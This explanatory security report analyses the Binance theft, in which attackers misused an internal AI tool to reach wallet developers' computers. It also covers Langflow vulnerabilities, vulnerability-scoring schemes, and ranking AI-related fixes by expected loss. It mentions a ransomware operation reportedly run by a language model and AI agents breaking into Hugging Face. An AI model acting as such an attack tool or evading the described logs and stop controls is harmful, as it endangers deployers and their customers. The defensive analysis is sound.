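In June, Engineer A wanted to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the incident, who said a search engine showed an advertisement for the malicious version above the real one. Binance reacted quickly, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

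Engineer B's profile on a genuine job-hunting platform mentioned Binance. A supposed project director contacted the engineer there and arranged a live video interview with someone posing as a personnel officer, then a second with the "CEO" of a nonexistent company. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the second interviewer set an assignment that contained the malicious code. The code gave the attackers access to Binance's systems and let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. They then removed traces of the break-in.

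AsiaOne's wording suggests that the first of the two wallet developers was Engineer A. If so, the attackers must have stolen A's new credentials too, since Binance had replaced the old ones in June.

The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet moves funds out of it by signing a transaction with a secret key. Binance had split the keys of its hot wallets, the ones connected to the internet, so that no single machine held a whole key. The attackers did not need a whole key because they had reached the internal service that produces signatures, and it signed their transactions outside the normal withdrawal process.

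The first transfers, in three smaller currencies, came to almost $400 million. After the alert, the attackers moved $1.4 billion in bitcoin. They then used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account give some of its rights to a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. Once the signing service had approved this, the attackers' own program could move money without further approval from Binance, so suspending withdrawals could not stop it. Subtracting the earlier amounts from the total leaves about $4.5 billion for this last stage, which means around 94% of the stolen value was moved after the alert. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and the company is covering its customers' losses.

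The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, called the accusation "absurd". Greig notes that the methods resemble those of dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. The resemblance fits the FBI's conclusion but is weak evidence by itself, because other criminals can copy well-known methods.

### What the tool could do

Binance calls the tool internal, so it was meant for staff. An attacker who controlled Engineer B's computer reached the tool and used it to help gain control of two other computers. AsiaOne and Greig do not name the tool or report which staff could use it, what permissions it had or whether it could act on its own. Binance is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers cannot use them.

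At least three explanations fit the published sequence:

- The tool had its own login, with access to many employees' computers, and obeyed whoever sat at B's.
- The tool acted with B's permissions, and these already extended to the wallet developers' computers. It would then have saved the attackers work without giving them any new access.
- The attackers altered the tool, or something it distributed, and the wallet developers ran the altered version.

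Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" best fits an altered tool, as does Greig's remark about replacing legitimate tools. But people also use "compromised" for a tool that works normally under the wrong person's control. Neither AsiaOne nor Greig mentions prompt injection, and an attacker who already controlled a user's computer could have typed the instructions without it.

Narrower permissions would have helped if the tool's own login was too powerful, but they would have done little against an altered copy running on a wallet developer's computer with that developer's permissions. A deployer can guard against an altered copy by having each computer check a cryptographic signature on the tool and its updates, and refuse any version that the company's release team has not signed.

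### How much of the theft depended on AI

Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool. None of the other steps needed AI. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX supports part of this, telling AsiaOne that experts and officials had warned about fake job interviews for years and that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, some of which used the same method.

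Segal's argument is convincing about how the attacker got into the company, but less convincing about the last stage. The Ethereum handover didn't need AI either, but it was so unfamiliar that Binance had to invent a way to cancel it while the money was leaving.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as drawing a different lesson, that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". He is right in general, since AI has made many attacks take less effort. But his claim lacks support as an explanation of this theft, because the published sequence of events doesn't show the attackers using any AI of their own. They may have used some to write the malicious code or prepare the interviews, but that is a guess.

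The access that led to the theft came from a fake job assignment. The headline of Landymore's article (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, offers a third interpretation, which blames the staff. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language. Engineer A was trying to install an AI coding tool, but any popular program would have served as bait, and Binance detected that intrusion.

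EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that co-CEO Yi He said on November 28, after the theft, that Binance had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them again. The article does not connect the looser permissions with the theft. If the internal tool gained access through them, Segal's case would be much stronger.

### The model as an insider

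In October 2026, before the theft, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He added that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

The comparison fits the Binance case in one important way, because the attackers exploited companies' tendency to check outsiders but trust whatever is already inside. A bank does not let even an honest cashier empty the vault alone. Under Nadella's rule, a deployer would likewise decide what an internal tool may do on the assumption that someone else will one day control it.

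It fits less well in other ways. A wallet developer who gets an odd request from a colleague can call to check, which a language model cannot do reliably. The prospect of being fired does not deter a model either. A model can also work on many computers at once, so a mistake can spread before anyone has looked at the first result. A deployer that gives a model the same access as a trusted employee is therefore giving it too much.

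Treating a model as an insider also works only as well as the company's rules for insiders. Since a breach in 2019, Binance has kept its departments separate under a "zero-trust" policy, which treats no user or device as safe just because it is inside the network. Yet someone got from Engineer B's computer to the wallets within weeks.

### What each control would have changed

Least privilege would have made a difference on October 20. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to the wallets, according to AsiaOne's source, and nothing suggests that Engineer B was one of them. A tool that B could use should therefore not have been able to control a wallet developer's computer. Without that route, the attackers would have had to deceive a wallet developer directly, as they had tried in June. The signing service should also have accepted requests only from the normal withdrawal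 system, so that controlling a developer's computer would not have been enough.

Giving an agent its own credentials lets a company distinguish its actions from those of the employee using it. The credentials should expire quickly and cover no more than the employee's own permissions. An agent with broader permissions becomes a way around the employee's limits, as the Slack agents were. Tying each employee's credentials to their own computer also helps. On October 29 the attackers used one developer's credentials on another developer's computer, which such a system would have refused. The attackers also controlled the first developer's computer, so they could have started the script there, but they would have had to keep that access for another nine days.

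A log of the tool's actions could also have helped during those nine days. A useful entry records who gave the instruction, from which computer, what the tool did and which system it changed. An entry showing that someone had used the tool from Engineer B's computer to gain control of two wallet developers' machines should have set off an alarm. The attackers were careful to delete their traces, so the log has to be kept where they cannot edit it, and someone has to look at it. Binance has expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour, which may spot such entries faster than staff could. If the attackers had replaced the tool with their own version, its log would have been useless, and Binance would have needed records from the computers the tool connected to.

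Human approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a transfer on a blockchain. The approver has to use a separate device, because an attacker who controls a computer can approve requests that appear on it. The approver also has to understand the request, since a handover of rights on Ethereum may move no money at first and still cost more than any single transfer.

Binance cannot have a person approve every customer's withdrawal, but it could require approval above a limit. Suppose its hot wallets could send at most $100 million an hour without a second person's approval. The theft lasted just under four hours, so the attackers would have got no more than $400 million. The limit would have to be higher if customers withdraw more than $100 million in a busy hour, as they may. It would also have to count a handover of rights to a wallet as a withdrawal of the wallet's full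 balance, since the signing service cannot control what happens afterwards.

Agents that make payments need the same kind of limit. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in x402, a set of software kits that AI agents use to pay for online services. A malicious service could request an agent's entire balance in a supported currency, and an agent that signed payments automatically would pay it unless its developer had set a maximum. The kits had no default maximum until August 18, 2026. An online shop has an easier option than an exchange because it can hold large refunds for a day, giving staff time to cancel them.

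Nadella wants the ability to stop a tool mid-task, which would have helped on October 20 if anyone had been watching. By October 29, the attackers were working from a developer's computer through the signing service, so switching off the AI tool would not have stopped them. Even shutting down the hot wallet services did not cancel the rights that the attackers' program already held.

A stop procedure therefore has to include cancelling whatever the tool, or the person misusing it, has already authorised. Binance had no such procedure ready for Ethereum. Because the key was split between machines, its engineers could not simply sign a cancellation and had to develop a special method first. They cancelled the last authorisation at 00:10 UTC on October 30, four hours and five minutes after the theft began and 14 minutes after the final transfer.

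## Langflow: deciding which weaknesses to patch first

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications. Developers arrange models, tools and data sources in a diagram, and a server runs the result. That server often holds the passwords and API keys for everything in the diagram. Since early 2025, researchers have reported dozens of flaws in Langflow, and its users, like any deployers who lack the time to fix every weakness immediately, have had to decide which updates to install first.

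### A flaw open to anyone on the internet

The best-known of these flaws is CVE-2025-3248. Langflow lets users write their own components in Python, and its server had an address for checking whether a piece of code was valid. As Sunkavally explains in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2025), the server did this partly by running any function definitions in the code. Python evaluates some expressions attached to a definition, even though it doesn't run the instructions inside the function, and an attacker could put commands in those expressions. The address didn't require a login, so anyone who could send the server one web request could run any code on it and read the administrator's password.

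Horizon3.ai, the security company where Sunkavally works, had trouble getting an answer from Langflow's developers and tried four channels in the first five days.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 22 | Horizon3.ai reports the flaw |
| March 5 | The developers add a fix to Langflow's public source code |
| March 31 | Version 1.3.0, which contains the fix, comes out |
| April 7 | The flaw appears in the public CVE catalogue |
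| April 9 | Another researcher publishes a working attack, and Horizon3.ai publishes its own account |
| April 10 | Decoy servers record the first request to the vulnerable address |
| May 5 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| May 26 | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

Users had ten days between the release and the first recorded request, but the release notes gave them little reason to hurry. The notes listed the change among the bug fixes as "auth current user on code validation", according to Ullrich (2025) in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*. By April 14, Ullrich's organisation, the SANS Internet Storm Center, had recorded about a thousand attempts, most of them seemingly from a single source that was checking which servers were vulnerable. In *SANS Stormcast Monday April 14th* (2025),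 Ullrich complained that Langflow had never properly acknowledged the flaw.

The fix put the address behind a login, but Langflow by design lets every logged-in user run code on the server, so anyone who got past the login could still do so. In July 2026, IBM, which now handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed that the same address still ran any code a logged-in user sent it (Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026)). It also disclosed that automatic login, a convenience feature, gave administrator access to anyone who requested it (Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026)). An outsider could combine the two to run code without a password again, more than 15 months after the original fix.

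Attackers also kept using the original flaw against unpatched servers. ManageEngine's *JADEPUFFER* describes a ransomware operation that got in this way and was first documented in July 2026. The security company Sysdig believes a language model ran the whole operation.

### How many servers are open

Sunkavally reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 500 Langflow servers in April 2025. Kovacs at SecurityWeek reported that Censys found more than 1,600 by mid-June. Neither count shows how many servers ran a vulnerable version. In 2026, Sysdig estimated that about 7,000 servers were under attack through a later flaw.

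Servers that run models directly are often open too. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, has no login and by default accepts requests only from the same computer, but many people change that setting. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco Talos found just over 1,100 Ollama servers on the open internet, about a fifth of which were ready to answer anyone's prompts. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000, but much of the difference is because they counted every server seen over 293 days. A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power for free, and can do more if the model has tools.

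Attackers are targeting this kind of software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the September additions to CISA's exploited list included LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to different companies' models.

### Twenty hours or five months

The time between a flaw's publication and the first attack varies widely. On March 17, 2026, Langflow's developers published an advisory about CVE-2026-33017, another flaw that let outsiders run code. Attackers used it within 20 hours, working only from the description, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. They collected database passwords and API keys. According to the same article, organisations take about 20 days to install a typical patch, 24 times as long as these attackers needed.

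Three days after that advisory, another was published for CVE-2026-33497, a flaw that let outsiders read files on the server. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the first attempt to exploit it to August 19, five months after the advisory and five weeks after someone published a ready-made test for the flaw. CrowdSec then counted 275 addresses trying to exploit it in 13 days. Most of a closely related sample belonged to one Amazon data centre region, so there may have been only a few attackers.

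The table shows how poorly the severity scores of some Langflow flaws match the attacks on them:

| Flaw | Severity score | Login needed | Reported attacks | On CISA's exploited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | No | 3 days after publication | Yes, after 28 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | No | Within 20 hours | Yes, after 8 days |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 8.7 | No | After 5 months | Not by August 27, 2026 |
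| CVE-2026-55255 | 9.9 | Yes | None before Sysdig's report | Not at the time of Sysdig's report |

A deployer who patched Langflow's flaws in order of severity score would have started with the one that had the weakest record of attacks.

### What the four schemes measure

The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. For most flaws that affect only the vulnerable component itself, version 3.1 adds two parts and rounds up to one decimal place:

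$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other letters stand for how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. The scorer chooses a word for each letter, such as "high" or "none", and a fixed table converts that word to a number.

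For CVE-2025-3248, all three kinds of damage are high (0.56 each), which gives an impact of 5.87. The attacker works over the network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85), which gives an exploitability of 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary account, the value for privileges would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. That is only one point lower, even though a login would keep out nearly everyone on the internet.

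Scorers' judgements can outweigh even the need for an account. In 2026, IBM reported a flaw at the same code-checking address that attackers could exploit only with an account. IBM still scored it at 9.9 because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Langflow, which the 2025 score did not assume. CVSS has optional parts for current attacks and for the deployer's own circumstances, but published scores usually leave them out.

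The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model, trained on past attacks, that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In July 2025 it gave CVE-2025-3248 a probability of 0.93, according to OpenCVE's *CVE 2025 3248* (2025). That figure covers attempts anywhere in the world, so the risk to a server that only ten employees can reach is much lower. EPSS also does not estimate how much damage an attack would do.

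CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the exploited list, contains flaws that have a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of attacks. It is the easiest of the four to use, since a flaw is either on it or not. Six Langflow flaws were on it by late October 2026. But CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed and reported an attack, and the list does not rank its entries. A decision to leave a flaw unpatched can also become wrong if the flaw is added later. The Hacker News reported that CVE-2025-34291, a Langflow flaw numbered in 2025, was added only in May 2026.

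Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that produces an instruction instead of a score. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Is there no known attack, a published demonstration or active exploitation?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does it give partial or total control of the software?
4. How much would the damage affect the organisation's work and the public?

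CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions for many flaws, and each organisation answers the fourth itself. The result is Track (patch on the normal schedule), Track* (patch on the normal schedule but watch closely), Attend (patch sooner than usual) or Act (patch as soon as possible).

On April 8, 2025, CISA's answers for CVE-2025-3248 were no exploitation, not automatable and total control, which lead to Track, or to Track* if the damage would be severe. CISA answered "not automatable" although an attack took only one web request, which a program can easily send. The decoy servers recorded attacks from April 10. On May 5 CISA changed its answers to active exploitation and automatable, which lead to Attend or Act. An organisation that relied on CISA's answers would have kept to its normal patching schedule for the first 25 days of recorded attacks.

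| Scheme | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Ease of attack and possible damage | Whether anyone is attacking, and whether outsiders can reach this server |
| EPSS | Chance of an attempt somewhere within 30 days | Damage, and the deployer's own exposure |
| Exploited list | Known attacks | Attacks nobody has reported, and any order of priority |
| SSVC | How urgently to act | A finer ranking within each group, and attacks later than its answers |

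None of the four schemes can establish whether a deployer runs the software, so a company needs an inventory of its servers and who can reach each one. It can then immediately patch any reachable server with a flaw on the exploited list. A flaw that lets outsiders run code on a public server deserves the same urgency even without known attacks, since attackers needed only 20 hours in March 2026.

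### Ratings made for AI flaws

These schemes mostly rate flaws that have a CVE number. EchoLeak has one because it affected a product with many customers. If an online shop's own assistant can issue refunds to strangers, no public catalogue will list that weakness, so the shop has to rate it itself.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is useful for prompt injection because it rates an injection by its result. An injection that steals another user's data is rated critical if it works without any action by the victim, and important, the next level down, if the victim has to click something. An injection that changes only what the attacker sees ranks much lower or falls outside the scheme. The shop's refund weakness would rank near the top because the stranger's email triggers a privileged action without any help from staff.

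OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has been developing a score for agents. A 2025 draft rates ten features of an agent, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, with up to one point each. It averages the total with the flaw's CVSS score, and lowers the result slightly if there are no known attacks. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7 would score 7.5 in an agent with 8 points, but 4.5 in a simple chatbot with 2.

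Averaging can lower the rating of a severe flaw. If a server flaw with a score of 9.8 is in a product with only 3 points, its rating falls to 6.4, although an attacker can still take over the server completely. A deployer should use this rating to compare weaknesses in how agents behave, not to postpone an ordinary software patch.

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues proposed a severity score based on security experts' rankings of the attributes of attacks. They objected that existing tools treated all files on a server alike, even though someone who can alter a model's training data can influence decisions far beyond the computer that stores it. They therefore included the connections between data and decisions in a map of the routes an attacker could take through the company.

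### Why a model is harder to patch than code

Programmers can usually find the lines that cause a software flaw. Langflow's file-reading flaw came from a function that put part of a web request straight into a file path. The developers added a check that the path stayed inside the right folder, and they could test it. They needed two attempts because the first check compared the paths as plain text, which is easy to get wrong. The flaw also let attackers read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. Anyone who had copied the key could still forge an administrator's token after the update, so CrowdSec advised users to replace it as well.

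A model has no faulty lines of code to correct. Its developers can add the failed input to the training data and retrain it, but AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security* points out that one example among millions may not change the result. The fix can also require data that nobody has. The essay mentions a code-writing model that suggested C code with memory flaws because much of the old public code in its training data had them. The model's engineers could neither remove nor repair all that code. When one input causes the trouble, the essay suggests having ordinary software override the model for that input.

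Retraining can also break the software around a model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on an examination of machine learning products with millions of users, where code that processed a model's output often expected the scores to follow a particular pattern. If a retrained spam filter scores all messages slightly higher, for instance, a fixed limit of 0.8 will block more legitimate mail. Some systems had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Weaknesses in the models therefore often remained for a long time.

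Evtimov and colleagues recommended leaving the model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, which engineers can update quickly. That is still a good way to gain time, but the adaptive attacks of 2025 got past most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. For an agent, removing a permission is often both faster and more reliable. The main options compare roughly as follows:

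| Measure | Speed | Completeness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code update | Minutes to days once a fix exists | Usually closes that flaw, but does not cancel stolen keys | May change settings or break connected software |
| Retraining | Hours to months | Makes similar attacks less likely to work | May change answers to unrelated questions and upset software that reads them |
| Filter | Minutes to days | Stops known attacks until someone rewords them | Blocks some legitimate messages |
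| Removed permission | Minutes, if the software has a switch | Stops that action completely, however the attacker words the request | Users lose a function |
| Withdrawal | Minutes for a hosted model | Stops new attacks through the model, but cannot recall copies or stolen data | Everyone loses the service |

These measures work best in sequence. The shop can switch off its assistant's refund tool within minutes and have staff handle refunds until the identity check in code is ready and tested. Retraining would come last, if the shop needs it at all.

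A shop that rents its model cannot retrain it, so it depends on the supplier. AI Village recommends that contracts state how accurate the model will be, how the parties will measure accuracy, and how quickly the supplier must act if the model falls short. The shop also has to test each new version, since an update that stops one attack may change the assistant's answers to ordinary questions.

### A worked ranking

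Suppose a company has four weaknesses and wants to know which to fix first. The figures here are invented. The probability is the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in a year, and the expected loss is that probability multiplied by the damage.

| Weakness | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Cost of fix | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a server open to the internet | 0.6 | $2 million | $1.2 million | $5,000 | $240 |
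| Email assistant that an outsider can get to send out data | 0.3 | $1 million | $300,000 | $20,000 | $15 |
| Jailbreak that produces rude text | 0.9 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $100,000 | $0.09 |
| Attack that needs the model's weights | 0.001 | $1 million | $1,000 | $200,000 | $0.005 |

The weights are the model's parameters, and here only the company has them. The table assumes that each fix works completely and counts one year of benefit. On these figures, the company should update the server, then restrict the email assistant, and leave the other two weaknesses alone. If it ranked the weaknesses by probability, it would start with the rude text and spend $100,000 to prevent a loss of $9,000.

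The first two decisions hold even if the estimates are poor. A fix pays for itself when the probability of the attack is higher than the cost of the fix divided by the loss. For the server, that threshold is $5,000 / $2 million, or 0.0025, so the company could have overestimated the probability by a factor of more than 200 and still be right to install the update. For the email assistant, the threshold is 0.02. The attack on the weights would have to become 200 times as likely before a fix paid for itself.

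If someone publishes the model's weights, attackers can work out adversarial examples on their own computers, as they did with Cylance's antivirus model. The probability of a successful attack could then rise overnight from 0.001 to 0.5. That would raise the expected loss from $1,000 to $500,000 a year, making it worth spending $200,000 to train a hardened replacement.

Whether the replacement model should now come second or third depends on the measure. It saves $300,000 after costs, slightly more than the $280,000 saved by restricting the email assistant, but it avoids only $2.50 of loss per dollar spent, compared with $15 for the restriction. If one team has to do both, the restriction should come before the replacement, because it takes a day and the retraining takes 90. Starting with the retraining would leave the assistant open for 90 extra days, at an expected cost of about $74,000,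 while starting with the assistant would delay the retraining by one day, at an expected cost of about $1,400. The order is then the server, the assistant, the replacement model and the rude text.

### Where expected loss misleads

Expected loss is an average, so it can be the same for very different risks. A 0.001 chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1 chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000. A small company with $500,000 in the bank would survive losing $10,000 but not $1 million. It should consider separately any loss it could not survive, and reduce that loss by buying insurance or holding less data, even when the expected loss alone would not justify doing so.

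The table also treats the four weaknesses as independent. An attacker who takes over the server may find the model's weights on it, or the keys the email assistant uses. In that case, updating the server would also lower the risk in two other rows and be worth more than $1.2 million. The rude text may be connected as well. If the trick that makes a chatbot swear also makes the email assistant obey a stranger, the swearing is an inexpensive early warning of a problem that would cost the company much more.

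A yearly probability also doesn't show how many times an attack happens. The jailbreak has a 0.9 chance of happening at least once, but it could happen 30 times. If each occasion costs $10,000, the yearly loss would be $300,000 and the fix would be worth its cost. Losses from fraudulent refunds do add up this way, but embarrassment probably doesn't, since the thirtieth rude reply attracts less attention than the first.

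Finally, few fixes stop every attack, although both this calculation and the break-even formula for robust models assume that they do. If a filter for the email assistant stopped only half of the successful attacks in a year, it would avoid $150,000 in losses, which is still a good return on its $20,000 cost.

### The cost of hurried patching

Updates can also cause damage, as Langflow's users found in October 2026. IBM disclosed two flaws with a severity score of 9.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixed them, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had both. Version 1.13.0 also turned off automatic login by default, a sensible change that could lock out users who had never set a password. Langflow's documentation warned them not to delete or reinstall the program to get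 back in, because they could permanently lose their work. Users therefore had to back up the database and secret key and prepare a password before updating.

On October 29, IBM published records for 29 further Langflow flaws. On December 3, it disclosed another flaw, in version 1.13.0, that let logged-in users access data they weren't authorized to see. Version 1.13.1 fixed it (Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026)), so anyone who had installed the October update had to update again within weeks.

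AI is adding to the pressure because models can now find unknown software flaws, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the patching itself can cause faults.

The article followed a series of outages between November 11 and 17, which affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed only the NSA's outage to patching flaws found by AI. That single case shows that a hurried patch can stop an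 important system, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the NSA would have been better off waiting.

A deployer can compare the two risks for its own systems. In the invented example, the open server has an expected loss of $1.2 million a year, or about $3,300 a day. If three days of testing would cut the chance of a $50,000 outage from 10% to 2%, testing would save $4,000 on average but add about $9,900 in expected losses from attacks, so the company should install the update at once. If staff alone could reach the server and the yearly probability of an attack were 0.02, the three-day delay would cost about $330, and the company should test first.

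Spreading the risk evenly over the year understates it just after a flaw becomes public, when many attackers are looking for unpatched servers. The public toolkit Metasploit soon included a module for the October flaws that connects to a Langflow server without a password and lists its tools. Such modules make vulnerable servers much easier to find.

The company can often act quickly and still test the update. Sunkavally advised in 2025 either updating Langflow or restricting network access to it, and a firewall rule to restrict access takes only minutes. The company can close the server to outsiders, test the update on a copy for three days, install it and open the server again. Customers lose the service for those three days unless the company has another way to provide it. Staff should also check the logs for anyone who got in before the server closed. If they find signs of an intruder,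 they have to replace every key and password the server held.
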